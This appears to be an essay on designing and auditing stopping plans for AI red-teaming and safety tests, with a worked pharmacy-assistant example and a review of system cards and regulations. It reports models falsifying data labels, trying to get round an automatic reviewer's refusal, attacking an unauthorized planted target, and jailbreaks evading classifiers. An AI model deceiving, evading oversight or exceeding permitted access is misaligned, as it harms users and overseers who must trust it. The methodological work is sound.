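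In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if both accurately measure the same thing, with the same harmful goals, definition of success and conditions for the attacker. They liken comparing rates that measure different things to judging one drug by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

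Tests run before and after a fix often differ in the number of attempts they allow. If an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, an attacker with 50 independent attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. A team that allowed 50 attempts before a fix and one attempt after it would report a large improvement even if the fix did nothing.

Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish direct attacks, which the attacker develops on the target itself, from transfer attacks, developed on another system. Prompts that attackers developed on the old version of a system were direct attacks on that version but are transfer attacks on the new one. For a fair comparison, attackers need the same time and resources to develop attacks against each version.

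*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes a recent retest. A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 had prompted US export controls, and in July 2026 the model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". This is good evidence that the classifier works against that technique, but little evidence that it works against other techniques or an attacker who adapts to it. Even with the known technique, an attacker who gets through 1% of the time will probably succeed within 100 independent attempts, unless the company notices the failed attempts and closes the account first.

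## Writing a stopping plan and auditing someone else's

A stopping plan is a dated document, written before testing starts, that lists the conditions for ending each test. It can be short. Someone outside the team should keep a copy so that readers can later check whether anyone changed it.

### What to settle before testing

The plan should state:

- the claim, including the test procedure, the limit and the acceptable risk of error
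- the unit that the team will count, such as questions, conversations, attacks or hours
- the scoring rule, including the judge's version and instructions, and what happens when two markers disagree
- when anyone will look at the results, and who will see them
- the result that ends the test as a failure
- the result that ends it as a success
- the budget, and what the team will report if the money or time runs out first (often "inconclusive")
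- the changes that restart the count
- who may override the plan, preferably someone who isn't responsible for the launch date
- what the team will publish after an override, which should include the original plan, every result so far and the reason

A new model, prompt, tool or safeguard creates a new system, so the team has to collect new results. If only the judge changes, the team can rescore the saved outputs, but it should publish both sets of scores. Otherwise it could switch judges until the system passed.

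### A pharmacy assistant before release

Suppose an online pharmacy wants to release an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. The developers first choose how many times the assistant should revise an answer before sending it. Next, a red team attacks the assistant. Both steps are likely to lead to changes, so the developers finish them before they freeze the system and run the benchmark and the safety test. Their plan is as follows:

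| | Refinement loop | Red team | Benchmark | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Each revision adds at least 2 points of accuracy | None, since the aim is to find failures | More than 85% of answers are correct | Fewer than 1% of conversations contain dangerous advice |
| Unit | Question with a known answer | Line of attack | New question | Conversation drawn at random from realistic ones |
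| Scoring | Fixed judge with an answer key | Two pharmacists confirm each failure | Fixed judge with an answer key | Two pharmacists read everything, and either can mark advice as dangerous |
| Looks | Once, after three revisions of every answer | Every 60 hours | Once, at the end | After every conversation |
| Stop for failure | First revision that adds less than 2 points | Any leak of a customer's records halts the release | 95% interval reaches 85% or lower | First dangerous answer |
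| Stop for success | All three revisions add enough | None | Whole interval is above 85% | 368 clean conversations |
| Budget | 1,000 questions | 240 hours, with 60 kept for testing a fix | 600 questions | Two attempts of 368 conversations |

Any change to the frozen system resets the safety count to zero and requires rerunning the benchmark. The pharmacists tell the product team about a failure but don't share the running count. Only the chief pharmacist can override the plan.

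The figure of 368 allows for one restart. A version that gave dangerous advice in exactly 1% of conversations would have about a 2.5% chance of getting through 368 without giving any, so the total chance of passing such a version over two attempts is about 5%. The test is demanding, since even a version with a harm rate of 0.1% passes only 69% of the time.

In the loop trial, accuracy rises from 88.0% to 90.2% after one revision, 91.4% after two and 92.1% after three. Only the first revision adds at least 2 points, so the assistant will revise each answer once. The red team uses 180 hours, and the developers fix what it finds. The frozen version then answers 541 of the 600 benchmark questions correctly, or 90.2%, with an interval from 87.8% to 92.6%.

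The first 350 safety conversations contain no failures. In conversation 351, a customer who is already taking paracetamol asks about a cold remedy, and the assistant says it is fine to take both. The remedy also contains paracetamol, so the customer could overdose.

The product manager suggests correcting the prompt and running the remaining 17 conversations. But a version that gave dangerous advice in 5% of conversations would still have a 42% chance of giving none in 17. Someone else suggests leaving the conversation out because few customers would ask such a question. The plan doesn't allow this either, because the conversation belongs to a sample that the team drew beforehand.

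Instead, the developers add a tool that looks up active ingredients. They write 40 new questions about pairs of products that share an ingredient and test both versions on them. The old version gives dangerous advice on nine and the new one on none. This is good evidence that the fix works beyond the original question, although the new version could still fail on up to about 7% of such questions.

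The red team spends its last 60 hours on the new version and finds nothing that needs a fix. The safety count starts again with 368 new conversations, because the assistant had already handled 350 of the old ones safely and reusing them would make the test too easy. At five minutes per conversation, the second attempt takes each pharmacist about 31 hours, which delays the release by about a week.

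All 368 conversations are clean. On the benchmark, the new version gets 530 of the same 600 questions right, or 88.3%, with an interval from 85.8% to 90.9%. It still passes, but it may have become slightly less accurate, perhaps because it now warns customers about harmless combinations. The developers also repeat the loop trial, since the new tool could have changed the correction and corruption rates, and find that one revision is still worthwhile. The company could then publish this:

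"Version 1 gave dangerous advice in conversation 351 of a planned 368. We added an ingredient check and tested version 2 on 368 new conversations, none of which contained dangerous advice. Allowing for both attempts, we have 95% confidence that version 2 gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of conversations like those we sampled."

A plan that allowed one failure in a longer test would have given the team an incentive to leave the paracetamol error in place, because fixing it would have restarted the count and could have delayed a pass. A plan that allows failures should therefore also specify which kinds the team must fix before release.

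### What developers disclose about stopping

Published reports rarely include a stopping plan. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found no standard for reporting them. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour for only three of the six. Testers with little time sometimes attacked the same area repeatedly because harmful outputs were easy to get there. The paper offers questions for planning and reporting such exercises, including whether testers had a time limit and what resources they used. An auditor should also ask why testing ended.

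The main public source is usually the system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is long and gives exact numbers for many tests, but it says much more about some kinds of testing than others:

| Test | Amount of testing disclosed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks | About 200,000 GPU-hours, for one part of the work | New jailbreaks, which OpenAI then mitigated |
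| Jailbreak testing by four private firms | No hours or number of attempts | No jailbreak that met the criteria |
| Gray Swan's hidden instructions in web pages and files | 1,810 attacks, with up to 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% estimated success rate |
| Apollo Research's test for falsified data | Three days in all for Apollo's testing, with 10,000 ordinary runs of this test | False labels in 17 runs |
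| UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking tasks, with internet use ruled out | 500 runs | Forbidden attacks in 2 runs |

The result from the four firms is the hardest to interpret. A jailbreak counted only if it got help that OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model able to do the task well, so the firms may have found weaker jailbreaks that didn't count. Without the number of hours or attempts, a reader can't tell whether "none" followed a week's work or a year's. OpenAI's account of this testing also gives no reason for ending it.

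Comparing hours of testing can also mislead. OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.6 reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attack. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is less than a third of that, but the two aren't directly comparable because the newer one covers only part of the work and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its newer attackers find more with the same computing power.

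Apollo's test shows that even a large number of runs may provide little evidence. Besides the 10,000 ordinary runs, Apollo did 20,000 in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause, and the model falsified no labels. By the rule of three, that puts the rate below about 0.015% for that one scenario. But in half of Apollo's samples at the highest effort setting, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

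Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its warnings to make a similar point about its own results, that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. It was also still testing its fixes for the jailbreaks it had found late in the process. Disclosing this is honest, but OpenAI doesn't state in the card how much testing the fixed system had received by then.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes another late failure. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October. It found that an early version, with the separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. SecureBio reported its first findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model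 four days later.

The updated version refused every request on the same task, but rerunning old prompts gives only weak evidence that a fix is general. The stakes were lower than they might seem, because versions with the full production safeguards had refused the task throughout. The dates are useful because a reader can work out from them that SecureBio had at most a week with the updated versions before its final report.

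Readers also need to check which version of a *test* produced a number. OpenAI revised its alignment tests on 22 September and ran them again. One of them measures how often a model tries to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5% on the first version of this test and 7.3% on the second. A developer that compared one model's score on the old version with another's on the new one could report a difference that came only from the test. OpenAI avoided this by publishing new scores for all the models. When it updated two smaller models in October, it also published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with its own sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment.

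Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two levels of safeguards. Fable has extra protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a jailbreak test of one does not test the other. The *System Card* (2026) for an earlier pair of models first said that Claude Fable 5 "performed best" on one benchmark at maximum effort, then corrected this to high effort. A reader who sees "best" should ask how many settings the developer tried. Anthropic's papers on its classifiers disclose more, including the participants, hours and queries for particular versions.

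Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to checking for dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life, so testing has no single end point and a reader needs to know when each check took place. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its cards, lists Gemini 4 Argon under 13 October 2026, but the dates in the index can mean either publication or the latest update. The blog thezvi criticized the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3, for not naming the outside testers. Named testers could confirm the basic facts, including how long they had to test the model.

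*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues that a reader should be able to trace a measurement to a safety claim, a mitigation and the risk that remains. Where a step is missing, the reader has to rely on the company's judgement. The reason for stopping is one of those steps, and an evaluator can state it in one sentence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that in a simulated corporate network built by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. A reader told only "11 of 12" would have assumed that the model failed one test.

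### What the law asks, and what drug regulators ask

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, it treats large enough samples, checks of statistical power and repeated runs as signs of a sound evaluation. It also asks companies to define acceptable risk in advance and to complete a new assessment before releasing any deliberate change that undermines a model's earlier safety case. This resembles a rule for restarting the count, but the code doesn't require a stopping rule for tests.

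California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must also explain how they decide that a modification is substantial and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't set a number of trials or require developers to explain why they stopped testing. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and auditors could then ask for stopping plans and test logs.

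Rules for drug trials are much more specific. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (ICH E9), an international guideline, says that researchers should plan interim analyses in advance and describe them in the protocol. It tells them to keep interim results from the staff who run the trial, since knowing the results could affect how staff treat or assess patients. A separate committee often reviews the data and recommends whether to continue the trial. If researchers run an unplanned interim analysis, their report should explain why it was necessary and how much bias it could have introduced.

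In the United States, sponsors of most drug trials after the earliest phase must also post their results in a public registry, along with the protocol and the statistical plan. If a trial ends early, they must say why. A reader can therefore compare the planned ending with the actual one.

AI developers could adopt nearly all of this, but their stopping plans would need much more detail about restarts, because developers often patch a model during testing, while researchers seldom change a drug in the middle of a trial.

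### Signs that the results decided when to stop

Without a plan, an auditor can still look for these signs:

- The number of trials is odd or differs between similar tests, with no explanation.
- The result only just passes.
- The report describes the final round but not the earlier ones.
- The last thing that happened before release was a fix, followed by a much smaller test than the one that found the problem.
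- The team discarded failed runs because of setup errors but didn't check the successful runs for the same errors.
- The judge, the threshold or the definition of a failure changed during testing, and the report gives only the later scores.

Each of these can have an innocent cause, such as a budget cut, so the test log is better evidence. An auditor can use it to recompute the result after every batch and see when it first passed. If a developer ran six tests and all six ended at the batch where the result first passed, the developer almost certainly used the results to decide when to stop.

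If the log contains every trial of an unchanged system, the auditor can still replace the published interval with a wider, anytime-valid one. No interval can correct for failed runs that the team deleted.

### When a fixed plan gets in the way

A plan can include only the risks that the team has thought of. OpenAI built one of the tests in the GPT-6 Astra card after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the test, a model gets extremely hard hacking problems, along with a planted, easier target that the model has no permission to attack. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A team that had refused to add tests to its original plan would have missed this difference.

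A stopping plan can set aside part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for unplanned tests of whatever the testers find interesting, requiring only that they record what they did. If they find a problem and the team wants to claim that it is rare, or that a fix has removed it, the team should write an addition to the plan and collect new results.

Urgency is a more serious objection. Suppose a month after release, someone finds a way to make the pharmacy's assistant reveal other customers' orders. The developers have a fix, but the full safety test would take a week, and customers' records would be exposed in the meantime. The company could switch the assistant off until the test is finished, which is the better choice if customers can phone a pharmacist instead.

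If it can't do that, the chief pharmacist can override the plan. The two pharmacists can read 90 conversations with the fixed version in one working day. If all are clean, they support a claim that the rate of dangerous advice is below 3.3%. The company can then release the fix, publish that weaker claim with the reason for the override, and continue testing the same version. It shouldn't claim "below 1%" until the version has passed all 368 conversations.
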